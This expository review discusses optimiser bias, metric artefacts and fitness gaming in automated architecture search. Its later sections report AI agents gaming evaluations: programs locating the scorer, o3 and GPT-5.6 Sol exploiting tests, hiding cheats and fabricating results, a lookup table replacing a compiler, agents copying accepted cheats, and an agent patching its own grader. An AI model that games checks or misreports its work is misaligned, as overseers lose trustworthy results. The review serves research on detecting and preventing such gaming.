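Jakub Kůdela drew attention to centre bias in 2022. In a follow-up, *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (2023), he tested 90 optimisers on 13 functions, first in their usual form and then shifted by a tenth of the search range. He divided each optimiser's error on the shifted function by its error on the original, then took the geometric mean of these ratios. A result near 1 means the shift made little difference, and he counted anything above 10 as centre bias.

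By this test, 47 of the 90 methods were biased, the earliest from 2012. The classical particle swarm passed with a ratio of 0.97, and an ant colony method for continuous problems passed with 0.74. A standard genetic algorithm scored 1.02. Several newer methods inspired by animal groups clearly failed, with ratios of about 1,900 for whale optimisation, 160,000 for Harris hawks and 890,000 for the grey wolf optimiser. The exact size of these ratios means little, because Kůdela treated every error below 10⁻⁸ as 10⁻⁸.

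Better results at the centre do not always come from such an operator. In *A Deep Dive into Effects of Structural Bias on CMA-ES Performance* (2024), variants of CMA-ES did best when the optimum was at the centre, even if their own bias was towards the edges. The shift test is still informative because it moves the optimum only a little.

A method can also pass the test and still favour some regions for reasons unrelated to the scores, which is called structural bias. Kononova, Corne and colleagues (2014) tested for this in *Structural bias in population-based algorithms* by giving every position a random score, so that an unbiased method should be equally likely to end up anywhere. A genetic algorithm drifted towards the centre, more strongly with a larger population. A swarm of five particles ended near the corners, and a swarm of 100 favoured one corner over the opposite one.

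The genetic algorithm drifts because it creates each child by mixing two parents. With the settings used, the children's coordinates have on average only 87.5 per cent of the population's variance before mutation. With random scores, nothing restores the lost variety, so the population contracts around its average, which stays close to the centre in a large population. The particle swarm result may depend on the settings, since this swarm kept its full velocity from step to step (w = 1), while IPPSO uses w = 0.73.

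*Structural bias in multi-objective optimisation* (Kudela, Bäck and van Stein, 2026) describes a software toolbox that automates this check with 39 statistical tests. The toolbox has detected bias in many of the best current single-objective optimisers.

### Does centre bias matter for architectures?

A search method that favours certain coordinates will also favour them in architecture search if its operators stay the same, but whether this helps depends on the encoding. In IPPSO's encoding, values in the middle of the range for a layer's first number represent a pooling layer, so a centre-biased method would try too many pooling layers, and one biased towards zero would try too many small convolutions. But if designers centre the range of widths on a good guess, the best width may be near the middle, and a centre-biased method could seem better than it is.

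The closest evidence comes from the design of buildings. In *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (2026), Harris hawks optimization came first on functions centred at zero but last when the same functions were shifted and rotated. Its advantage did not carry over to three real engineering problems, where it finished in the lower half, though it might still hold in an encoding of neural networks.

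Structural bias should matter most when the scores contain little information. Kononova and colleagues report that its effects are stronger on difficult problems. Late in an architecture search, when noise can outweigh the differences between candidates, the operators may therefore determine where the search goes. Designers can check for this by changing the encoding but not the architectures, for example by renumbering the operations or extending a range on one side. If the choice of architecture changes systematically, the encoding is influencing the result.

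### An experiment that would settle the question

The evidence does not show that swarms in general are more prone to false scores than other searches. The standard particle swarm is vulnerable because it never re-scores its personal and global bests, but evolutionary searches that keep old scores are vulnerable too, and re-evaluation helps both. None of these studies compared swarms with other methods on an architecture search whose evaluator had a known flaw.

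Such an experiment would take little compute on NAS-Bench-201 because it would need no new training. Researchers could give the same number of evaluations to random search, a genetic algorithm that keeps its best members, ageing evolution, a particle swarm and an ant colony. The swarm and the genetic algorithm would each run with and without re-evaluation. All methods would search the same architectures, with several different numberings of the operations to average out structural bias.

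The evaluator would have four versions: exact scores, scores with random noise, scores with a two-point bonus for a particular combination of operations that lowers true accuracy, and scores with both the noise and the bonus. For each search, the researchers would record the winner's true accuracy, how far its score exceeds that accuracy, and how many evaluations went to candidates with the bonus. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, each method would need 128 runs for a 0.1-point difference between two methods' averages to equal two standard errors.

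With noise alone, the standard swarm should do worse than ageing evolution, and re-evaluation should remove most of the difference. With the bonus, re-evaluation should have no effect, because the bonus is a systematic error. A method may also find the bonus more often because it is better at raising fitness. The comparison therefore has to show which method has the lower true accuracy at the same fitness.

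## How can a candidate raise its score by changing what is measured?

Some settings affect both the model and the test. A search that is free to change such a setting can raise a candidate's fitness by making the test easier, without breaking any rule. RecEvolve, the agent system that Pan and colleagues ran on one of Google's recommendation models, did this by changing the batch size.

### RecEvolve's smaller batches

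In RecEvolve, a central program passes work to three kinds of agent. One proposes a change, one reviews the proposal and one writes the code. The system then trains the changed model. It keeps the change if the main metric rises by more than a set margin and the secondary metrics stay above a threshold. Otherwise, it restores the previous version.

The recommendation model has two networks, called towers. One turns a user into a list of numbers and the other does the same for an item. The better the two lists match, the higher the item ranks for that user. Each training batch pairs each user with an item they chose, and the other users' items in the batch serve as that user's wrong answers.

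In one exploratory session, RecEvolve cut the batch size from about 8,000 to about 1,000. The correct item was then compared with fewer incorrect ones, which inflated the metrics until people noticed and restored the earlier version.

Suppose that, for a given user, 1 per cent of all wrong items score higher than the right one. In a batch of B pairs there are B − 1 wrong items, so the right item's expected rank is 1 + 0.01(B − 1). The same model, with the same weights, then gets these results:

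| Measure | Batch of 8,192 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rank of the right item | 83 | 11 |
| Chance that it ranks in the top 50 | below 0.1% | almost 100% |
| Training loss of a model that guesses at random (ln B) | 9.0 | 6.9 |

Pan and colleagues don't report how much the metrics rose. All the metrics they list depend on the rank of the correct item, so an easier ranking task would improve all of them, and a threshold on the secondary metrics would not expose the shortcut.

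This was fitness gaming but not tampering, because batch size is an ordinary hyperparameter. They call it reward hacking, but a random search over batch sizes would also have kept the smaller batch.

RecEvolve also found real improvements. In its main session, it completed 41 experiments in about two days and raised NDCG, a metric that gives more credit the closer the right item is to the top of the list, from 0.480 to 0.575, a 20 per cent increase. The largest gain came from giving more weight to training examples that people had watched for longer. Google then tested the winning model on live traffic. User satisfaction rose by 3.77 per cent, a measure of unique content rose by 7.44 per cent, and users found new items faster. Live users don't choose from a training batch, so the batch-size shortcut can't explain these gains. The live test is good evidence that the model improved, although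 it used different measures from the offline test, and Pan and colleagues give no margins of error.

Using one batch size for every candidate would stop the search from changing the test. But a test with few wrong items can still pick the wrong winner, as Krichene and Rendle show in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*. Take a catalogue of 10,000 items. Recommender A ranks the right item first for 10 per cent of users and halfway down the list for everyone else. Recommender B always ranks it 51st. The table gives the average of 1/rank, where higher is better:

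| Wrong items in the test | Recommender A | Recommender B |
|---|---|---|
| All 9,999 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 100 drawn at random | 0.12 | 0.79 |

A is five times better on the full catalogue, but B looks far better on the sample because it ranks only 50 items above the right answer, and 61 per cent of samples contain none of them. Krichene and Rendle recommend avoiding sampling for such metrics, and offer corrections for studies that have to sample. ROC AUC is an exception, according to *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022). It measures how often the right item ranks above a random wrong one, which doesn't depend on how many wrong items there are. But B would score higher than A on ROC AUC even on the full catalogue, so it is a poor substitute if only the top of the list matters.

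### Language models that can read ahead

A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from those before it. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. To save time, the model receives a whole passage during training and evaluation and makes all its predictions at once. Each token to be predicted is therefore already in the input, one position further on, and only the architecture keeps it from reaching the position that predicts it.

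Any layer that mixes information across positions can break this separation. Attention layers normally use a mask to hide later positions, but a model may also average over blocks of text or pass a running summary along the sequence. *Attention is Just Another Name for Coupling?* (2026) describes a model that summarises text in blocks and feeds the summaries back to individual positions. Each position has to use the summary of the previous block, because the summary of its own block includes later tokens. Using the wrong block would be a tiny coding error, and according to the paper, it could go unnoticed in the loss curves.

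Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, report three such faults from their own development work. In one, two shifts of the output were each correct alone but together exposed one future token. In another, a custom attention layer attended equally far in both directions. None of the three caused obvious anomalies in the usual training records.

Such a leak lowers the loss without making the model better at writing text. The advantage disappears when the model generates text, because the next token doesn't exist yet. Re-evaluation with new seeds, longer training and fresh validation data can all miss the leak, because every passage scored this way includes the tokens the model has to predict.

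A complete leak is easy to spot because the loss falls towards zero, but a small one looks like an ordinary improvement. Suppose that the honest loss is 3.300, and that the loss drops to zero wherever the next token leaks:

| Positions with a leak | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.297 |
| 1 in 128 | 3.274 |
| 1 in 20 | 3.135 |
| All | 0 |

A layer that processes text in blocks of 128 tokens could produce the result in the third row through an error at one position per block. The resulting loss would pass Prime Intellect's record threshold of 3.27859, which the loss without the error misses.

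A hyperparameter can also control the size of a leak. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token normally goes to the few experts that score highest for it. In expert-choice routing, each expert instead takes the highest-scoring tokens from a group. This spreads the work evenly, but it means that whether an expert takes a given token depends on the scores of later tokens in the group.

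Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information this routing can carry. With N experts and an average of K per token, a layer can leak more than

K log₂((1 − R)/R) bits per token, where R = K/N

With 16 experts and two used per token, this is 5.6 bits per layer, or about 50 bits for nine layers. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits.

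They then trained a two-billion-parameter model with different group sizes. Reducing the group from 8,192 tokens to 512 caused an abnormal drop in loss of about 10 per cent. Shuffling the tokens before grouping them, which puts most neighbouring tokens in different groups, reduced the drop. This supports leakage as the cause. A search that could choose the group size would have picked 512 for its lower loss.

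The size of the drop is a poor measure of the size of the leak. The paper's other models had losses of just over 2, and a tenth of that is about 0.3 bits per token, far less than the 50 bits the routing could carry. A model trained for longer, or a different candidate, might learn to use more of that capacity. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how to configure mixture-of-experts models, avoided expert-choice routing partly because of this leak.

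Published code can also contain leaks. Kim and colleagues found one in the code for two released language models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, which process text in chunks of 256 and 128 tokens, respectively. An error in passing information between chunks let later tokens affect earlier positions. The faulty code runs when optional software for faster computation is missing, so it doesn't necessarily affect the models in normal use. A model trained without a leak may also gain nothing from one introduced later. In an architecture search, though, a candidate with a leak is trained with it, so its weights can adapt to use it.

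The risk is greatest when candidates are free-form code. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) presents Genesys, a system in which language-model agents write new building blocks for language models. Each block must pass a set of tests before training, including a causality check.

### Perplexity and the choice of vocabulary

A search may vary a language model's vocabulary, the list of tokens the model can use, because its size determines the size of the model's first and last layers. The vocabulary also determines how many predictions a text requires. Perplexity, a common measure of language models, is e raised to the average loss per token, so a search can lower it by splitting the same text into more tokens that are easier to predict. For example, after the letters "archit", the rest of "architecture" is nearly certain.

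Bits per byte divides the total loss by the length of the original text instead:

bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Here are three invented ways of splitting the same 1,000 bytes of text:

| Tokens used | Number of tokens | Total loss | Loss per token | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 250 | 750 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 1.08 |
| Short | 400 | 800 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 1.15 |
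| Long, each followed by a fixed filler | 500 | 750 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.08 |

The model with short tokens has a higher total loss, so it is worse at predicting the text, but its perplexity is much lower. In the third row, the filler is always the same, so predicting it adds no loss. Adding it therefore halves the loss per token without improving the model's predictions of the text. Measured in bits per byte, the model with short tokens is the worst and the other two are tied.

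Karpathy's autoresearch uses bits per byte, so a change of vocabulary alone doesn't give its candidates this advantage. All candidates must still be scored on the same passage, because a fixed number of tokens covers more text when the tokens are longer. The tokens must also preserve the text exactly. If a vocabulary replaces every rare character with one "unknown" token, bits per byte falls because the model no longer has to predict which character it was.

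### Alternating food and poison

A candidate can also exploit a pattern in the test that it did not create. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, used evolution to study catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, reports that an unintended pattern in the data undermined the experiment.

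Each network encountered a series of objects and received a reward or punishment for eating them. In every generation, the researchers randomly changed which objects were edible, so networks couldn't inherit this knowledge and had to learn it during their lifetimes.

The fitness function was meant to measure learning, but food and poison always alternated, so a network could score highly by remembering whether the last object was food or poison and predicting the opposite. The search produced networks that did this with almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem.

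The same collection includes a closer parallel to RecEvolve. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved the bodies of soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, which made the time steps so long that the robots' lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out, giving the robots free energy that let them drift quickly across the ground. A robot's size was a legitimate design choice, but it also affected how accurately the simulator measured its speed.

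### The common cause

In all these cases, the search can vary something that the metric depends on for reasons unrelated to quality. Let M(m, c) be the score of a trained model m under test conditions c, such as the number of wrong items or the length of a time step. Designers usually treat c as fixed. If a candidate's settings change it, the measured gain of a new candidate over an old one has two parts:

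M(new, c_new) − M(old, c_old) = [M(new, c_old) − M(old, c_old)] + [M(new, c_new) − M(new, c_old)]

The first bracket compares the two models under the old conditions, and the second is the effect of changing the test. In the batch-size example, the model's weights stay the same, so the first bracket is zero and the whole improvement comes from the second.

The food experiment is different because all candidates took the same test and the second bracket was zero. Its metric depended on whether a network could track its last outcome. The search could change that ability, and because the order was fixed, the ability was enough to score well. Comparing candidates under equal conditions would therefore not have exposed the flaw.

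### Finding these variables before a search

Designers can look for such dependences with one or two trained models, before they spend the search budget.

1. **List the test conditions.** The list should include the number of wrong answers, the number of predictions per text, the inputs available to each prediction, the order of the examples and any numerical step size. For each one, the designers trace through the code whether a setting in the search space can change it.

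2. **Rescore one trained model.** They change each setting on the list without retraining the model. The weights stay the same, so a change in score larger than the noise comes from the test. Rescoring one of RecEvolve's models with batches of 1,024 and 8,192 would have measured the second bracket directly.

3. **Make a change that can't affect quality.** Some settings, such as the vocabulary, can't change after training. The designers can instead add a filler after every token, as in the earlier example, and recalculate the score. Perplexity falls and bits per byte doesn't.

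4. **Remove the information that the task should require.** The score should then drop to chance, and chance should be the same for every setting. If the designers pair users with random items, the "right" one lands in the top 50 about 0.6 per cent of the time in a batch of 8,192 and 4.9 per cent of the time in a batch of 1,024. In the food experiment, hiding the objects from the networks would have left their scores high. For a language model, the designers can train briefly on random tokens. With 50,000 equally likely tokens, no model without a leak can have an expected loss below ln 50,000, or 10.8, on fresh random text.

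5. **Fix the evaluator.** Banning a setting from the search also rules out its legitimate uses. A smaller batch might really help training, so the better remedy is to let the search choose the training batch but rank every model against the same full catalogue.

Testing 20 settings one at a time, with two values each, takes 21 scores, while testing every combination would take over a million. But testing one at a time can miss faults that appear only when two conditions coincide. For example, a leak between chunks of 256 tokens can't appear in a shorter text, so the first checks by Kim and colleagues, which used sequences of 48 tokens, couldn't have detected one.

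The list can also be incomplete. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who evolved a physical circuit to produce a steady 25 kHz signal. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio receiver. It amplified signals from nearby computers, and those signals were stable enough during the two-millisecond test. A list of the circuit's switches and transistors would not have included the computers in the room. The researchers discovered this when they examined the circuit's output on an oscilloscope. For this reason, it is also worth running a small trial search and inspecting how its winners get their scores.

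## What changes when language-model agents write the candidates?

A classical architecture search picks every candidate from a fixed search space. DARTS can choose a skip connection where a convolution would be better, and a particle swarm can choose too many filters, but neither can return a network that opens the file of validation answers. A language-model agent writes code, and the evaluator runs that code, often on the same computer as the scoring program. Its search space therefore includes candidates that read, alter or bypass the evaluator.

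An agent can also model how the scoring works. An evolutionary search uses only the scores of past candidates, but an agent may have the scoring code or error messages from earlier runs in its input, and it learned to program from examples that include many testing programs. This matters because tampering usually takes several lines of code that work only together. A language model can write them all at once, whereas random changes almost never produce the full set, and selection can't build it up gradually because an incomplete set earns no extra score.

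Even a model that seldom tampers can ruin a search. If each candidate tampers with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K candidates does so is 1 − (1 − q)^K:

| Chance per candidate | 10 candidates | 160 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 15% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 80% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

AgentNAS allows at most 160 evaluations. One successful exploit is often enough to determine a search's result, because it can score higher than any legitimate candidate and the search keeps the highest score.

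The risk of fitness gaming grows as agents write a larger share of the process. In the setup that AIRA2 replaced, agents even reported their own scores.

### Programs that looked for the scorer

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) compares 15 search procedures in which a language model repeatedly rewrites earlier solutions. In one of its five tasks, CloudCast, the model writes a program to find the cheapest way to transfer data between cloud providers. The score is 1/(1 + cost), with the cost in dollars.

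The best genuine programs scored about 0.010, which corresponds to a cost of $99. Some programs written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored above 0.015, which would mean a cost below $66. The researchers read the code and found that these programs did not plan transfers from the information provided. One looked for the scoring functions while running and tried to use them to pick the best of the possible solutions.

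The plan such a program picks may really be efficient on the test transfers, but the score still overstates the program's quality as a planning algorithm, because the scorer won't be available in real use. A classical search over a planning algorithm's settings could not have produced this program.

Sakarvadia and colleagues removed the false results by discarding every CloudCast program that scored above 0.015. Their comparison required this. The average best scores they report for different groups of procedures all lie between 0.0095 and 0.0098, and a single false score of 0.015 would raise the average of a group of 12 by about 0.0004, which is more than that range. But a cut-off works only if somebody knows roughly how good a legitimate solution can be. It would also discard a real breakthrough and miss a program that tampered but scored only 0.012. Because the researchers applied it after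 the searches, it couldn't stop programs with false scores from serving as parents for later ones.

### When the agent can see the scoring function

METR, an organisation that tests AI models' abilities, found the same kind of behaviour on machine-learning research tasks a year earlier. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model eventually exploited the scoring in every run of one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Such behaviour was over 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, METR's broader set of software tasks.

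A possible reason is that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have drawn o3's attention to that option. METR adds that the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and that the software around the model differed, so the comparison can't separate the three explanations. In many agent-run architecture searches, the agent can also read the code that computes its score.

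A small follow-up, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, ran o3 ten times on a task about making training more efficient. A language model that judged the runs found exploitation in all ten. Clearer instructions did not help, but an instruction that gave the model a fuller scenario to work in reduced the count to three out of ten. If that instruction had no effect, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur by chance about once in 650 experiments. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the author tried more than one instruction and the best of several results is partly due to luck.

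o3 is now an old model, but newer ones have not outgrown the problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model took advantage of flaws in the testing software, obtained solutions that it was not supposed to see and attempted to hide what it had done. R&D World quotes OpenAI's own documentation, which acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

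These results don't establish a trend between 2025 and 2026, because the 2026 test used software tasks instead of RE-Bench. The rate also covers only the cheating that METR detected, so better detection alone would raise it.

The 2026 test shows how much the treatment of cheating can change a measurement. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts runs with cheating as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours, according to The Decoder, and METR considered none of the estimates reliable. An automated search counts every high score as a success by default, unless the evaluator detects the cheating.

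### More search against a visible score

Longer searches might solve the problem by themselves if agents later replaced their early, crude shortcuts with proper solutions. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SpecBench* on 30 programming tasks, from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might require both in one query. Every task has a reference program that passes both sets of tests, so full marks are possible.

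The gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies. One strategy searched a tree of solutions, one always refined the latest version, and one refined a single line of versions but kept the best so far, as Karpathy's autoresearch does.

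More search did not close the typical gap, which stayed above zero throughout the runs and grew late in the search for two of the strategies. The worst tenth of runs had large gaps from beginning to end, and these often widened. Keeping the best version found so far made the curve flatter but did not bring the gap to zero.

Selection can make the result worse. In one run, the agent's task was to write a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a processor. Early in the search, the agent produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines. Later it produced a 2,900-line table that returned stored answers for the visible test programs.

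| Candidate | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 53% | 43% |
| Table of stored answers | 97% | 0% |

The search discarded a partly working compiler and returned the table, which could not compile anything new. This is a clear case of fitness gaming. Whether it is also tampering is borderline, because the agent had permission to read the visible tests.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Far more often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. In one database, grouping rows failed whenever the column came from a joined table, so the program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but the hidden tests are also harder, and an honest programmer of limited skill would do worse on them too. Their further experiment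 supports this reading. When they added visible tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points for one database, but it rose by 25 points for the compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. On those tasks, the agents seem to have been limited more by ability than by a lack of information.

An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, reports a steeper rise. Agents tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran on its own, and the researchers then measured how fast a whole network trained with it. After 10 steps, the share of tasks where the kernel ran faster on its own was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share where training was faster. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points.

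Some of this rise may not come from shortcuts. Doubling the speed of an operation that takes 2 per cent of training time makes training only about 1 per cent faster, and a small timing error can hide that gain. As a search finds more of these real but small gains, the gap between the two shares grows. The figures are good evidence that an operation's speed in isolation is a poor guide to training speed, but weaker evidence that agents exploit the test more as the search continues.

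### A lineage in which the rate fell

Selection doesn't always push agents towards more gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a search whose candidates are research agents. At each step, an outer agent rewrites the code around the language model in the current best agent. This code controls what the model sees and which solutions it develops further. The new agent then works on a set of optimisation tasks, guided by visible scores. The system grades the agent's final solutions on data the agent never saw, and keeps the agent only if its average grade beats the current best.

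In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The researchers then tested three agents from this lineage on writing GPU kernels, a type of task not used in the selection. They used each kernel in training one of three networks, which gave 38 kernel-network pairs. They counted a pair as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2 per cent faster on its own but lost over half of that gain, or crashed, in training.

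| Agent | Reward-hacking rate | Pairs out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| After 47 steps | 39% | 15 |
| After 85 steps | 32% | 12 |
| Built by people | 39% | 15 |

All four agents used the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the change came from the surrounding code. If the pairs were independent, the 23-point fall from the first agent to the last would have a standard error of about 11 points, so it is fairly good evidence of a real change. The last agent leads the human-built one by three pairs, which could easily be chance. The human-built agent is a product of the researchers' company, Weco AI, and the other three all come from a single run.

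Srikanth and colleagues say that they cannot tell from the rates which rewrites caused the fall. One possible cause is that whenever the final agent requests code, it adds a reminder that hidden data will decide the score and that general solutions are better. A rule against picking solutions with a lucky high score is an unlikely cause, because when the researchers replayed it on the test runs, they found that it had never changed the choice.

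The results also don't show that the later agents tampered less. The test measured gains that disappear in training, and a kernel that works well only under the test conditions can produce such gains without interfering with the scoring. If the researchers timed whole training runs, as in the earlier kernel study, some honest kernels would count as reward hacking here too.

The scoring script for one task crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent added a patch that prevented this. The researchers present the patch as a repair of a broken evaluator, and it probably was one. But it also changed the evaluator in a way that could raise the agent's own grade. Whether such a change is a repair or tampering depends on whether the designers would approve of it, and the loop accepted this one because of its grade, not because anyone had approved it.

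The falling rate is consistent with SpecBench because the searches selected on different scores. The SpecBench searches kept whatever did best on tests the agent could see, while the outer loop in the lineage selected on hidden data. About a quarter of the rewrites it graded and rejected had beaten the current best on the visible score. Some of these were probably lucky on the visible data, but a loop that used only the visible score could have accepted and built on them.

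### How cheating spreads through a shared record

In an evolutionary search, a shortcut passes from a candidate to its descendants. Language-model agents can also pick up a shortcut from earlier candidates in their input. The planner in AgentNAS reads a leaderboard of past candidates before it proposes new ones, and many other systems put earlier successful programs into the model's input. A candidate with a false score can therefore influence every later candidate, including those that do not descend from it.

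Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this effect in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade tailoring code to particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

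When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this rise to one sentence telling teams that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when given this sentence. Of 68 team agents with an empty record, 4 cheated when the sentence was left out. Most instructions for an automated search similarly tell the agent which score the system will use to keep or reject its work.

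Once the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Some of this difference could come from the problems, since a problem that tempts one agent probably tempts its teammates. Later experiments removed this possibility by planting the cheats. The table gives the percentage of agents who cheated:

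| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other models from the same company or in other settings. Vaid cites work by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

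Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered the share of agents who copied it from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record (34 per cent) still cheated.

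Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take the acceptance of earlier cheats as permission, which fits the higher rates for accepted cheats and the agents' written reasoning, which often cited the acceptance. The record also shows them how to cheat, because it contains working code that passes a test every honest solution fails. That would explain why rejected cheats spread too. The experiments support both explanations, and both could apply to a search that stores false candidates in its archive.

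Cheating also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference largely disappeared (39 against 32 per cent). Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, even though nothing in the record was labelled as accepted. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

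Warnings from honest agents in the team chat helped mainly before a cheat was marked as accepted in the record. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82 per cent if it was marked as accepted.

Suppose that 16 agents each submit one candidate per round, and that each has a 4 per cent chance of cheating while the archive contains only honest work. The chance of at least one cheat is then roughly 48 per cent in the first round and 86 per cent within three rounds. If the evaluator accepts that cheat and the other agents can read it, nearly all of them may copy it in the next round.

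The problems in these experiments were impossible to solve without cheating, which probably made agents more likely to copy than they would be in a search where real improvements exist. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about four fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

### How far the results apply to architecture search

None of these experiments was an architecture search, and they also counted different things:

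| Source | What the agents wrote | What counted as false |
|---|---|---|
| Sakarvadia and colleagues | Programs that plan data transfers | Seeking out the scorer |
| METR, 2025 | AI research code | Exploiting the scoring of a task |
| METR, 2026 | Solutions to software tasks | Cheating that METR detected |
| Zhao and colleagues | Large programs | Passing more visible than hidden tests |
| Srikanth and colleagues | GPU kernels | Speed gains mostly lost in training |
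| Vaid | Short programs | Passing a test with a wrong answer |

The RE-Bench task on efficient training is the closest match to architecture search, because the agent edits training code to improve a metric. AIRA2 is also close, since its agents write scripts that include the choice of model, but its researchers attributed the false perfect scores they saw to bugs. The seed change that autoresearch kept in its search over training scripts was a false improvement that required no tampering.

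The rates therefore don't apply directly to architecture search. A cheating rate of 94 per cent on impossible problems is weak evidence of how often an agent would cheat when a better layer or learning rate could raise its score honestly. Architecture searches also tend to evaluate fewer candidates, because each one needs training, so rare tampering has fewer chances to appear.

The mechanisms carry over to searches that are set up the same way. If an agent's code can access the scorer, it can tamper with the score whether it plans data transfers or trains a network. If agents read an archive of high-scoring candidates, a candidate with a false score can spread through an architecture search as it does through a team of programmers. But an agent cannot tamper through its candidates if it can only return an entry from a fixed set such as NAS-Bench-201 and separate code looks up the accuracy.

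## How can an evaluation be built to catch false scores?

A search over a fixed table of trained architectures offers few ways to cheat, but it can only find designs already in the table. If language models write new code during the search, the evaluator has to handle whatever they write. ASI-Arch is a good test case because its designers expected false scores, built in several defences and published results for 105 of the architectures that passed them.

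### From 1,773 small runs to five large ones

Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, used language-model agents to improve DeltaNet, a language model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every token with every other. One agent proposes a new layer and writes its code, another trains it and fixes crashes, and a third analyses the results for the next round. The system keeps the 50 candidates with the highest fitness. It draws each parent at random from the top ten and shows the agent four of the other 40 as examples. The revised version of the paper, from 2026, gives these numbers:

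| Stage | Candidates | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small runs | 1,773 | 20 million | 1 billion |
| Passed the first filter | 1,350 | | |
| Scaled up | about 150 | 340 million | 1 billion |
| Beat the baselines | 105 | | |
| Trained at the largest size | 5 | 1.3 billion | 15 billion |

The first filter removed only a quarter of the candidates. Most of the selection came in the next step, where about one in nine moved on to a larger model.

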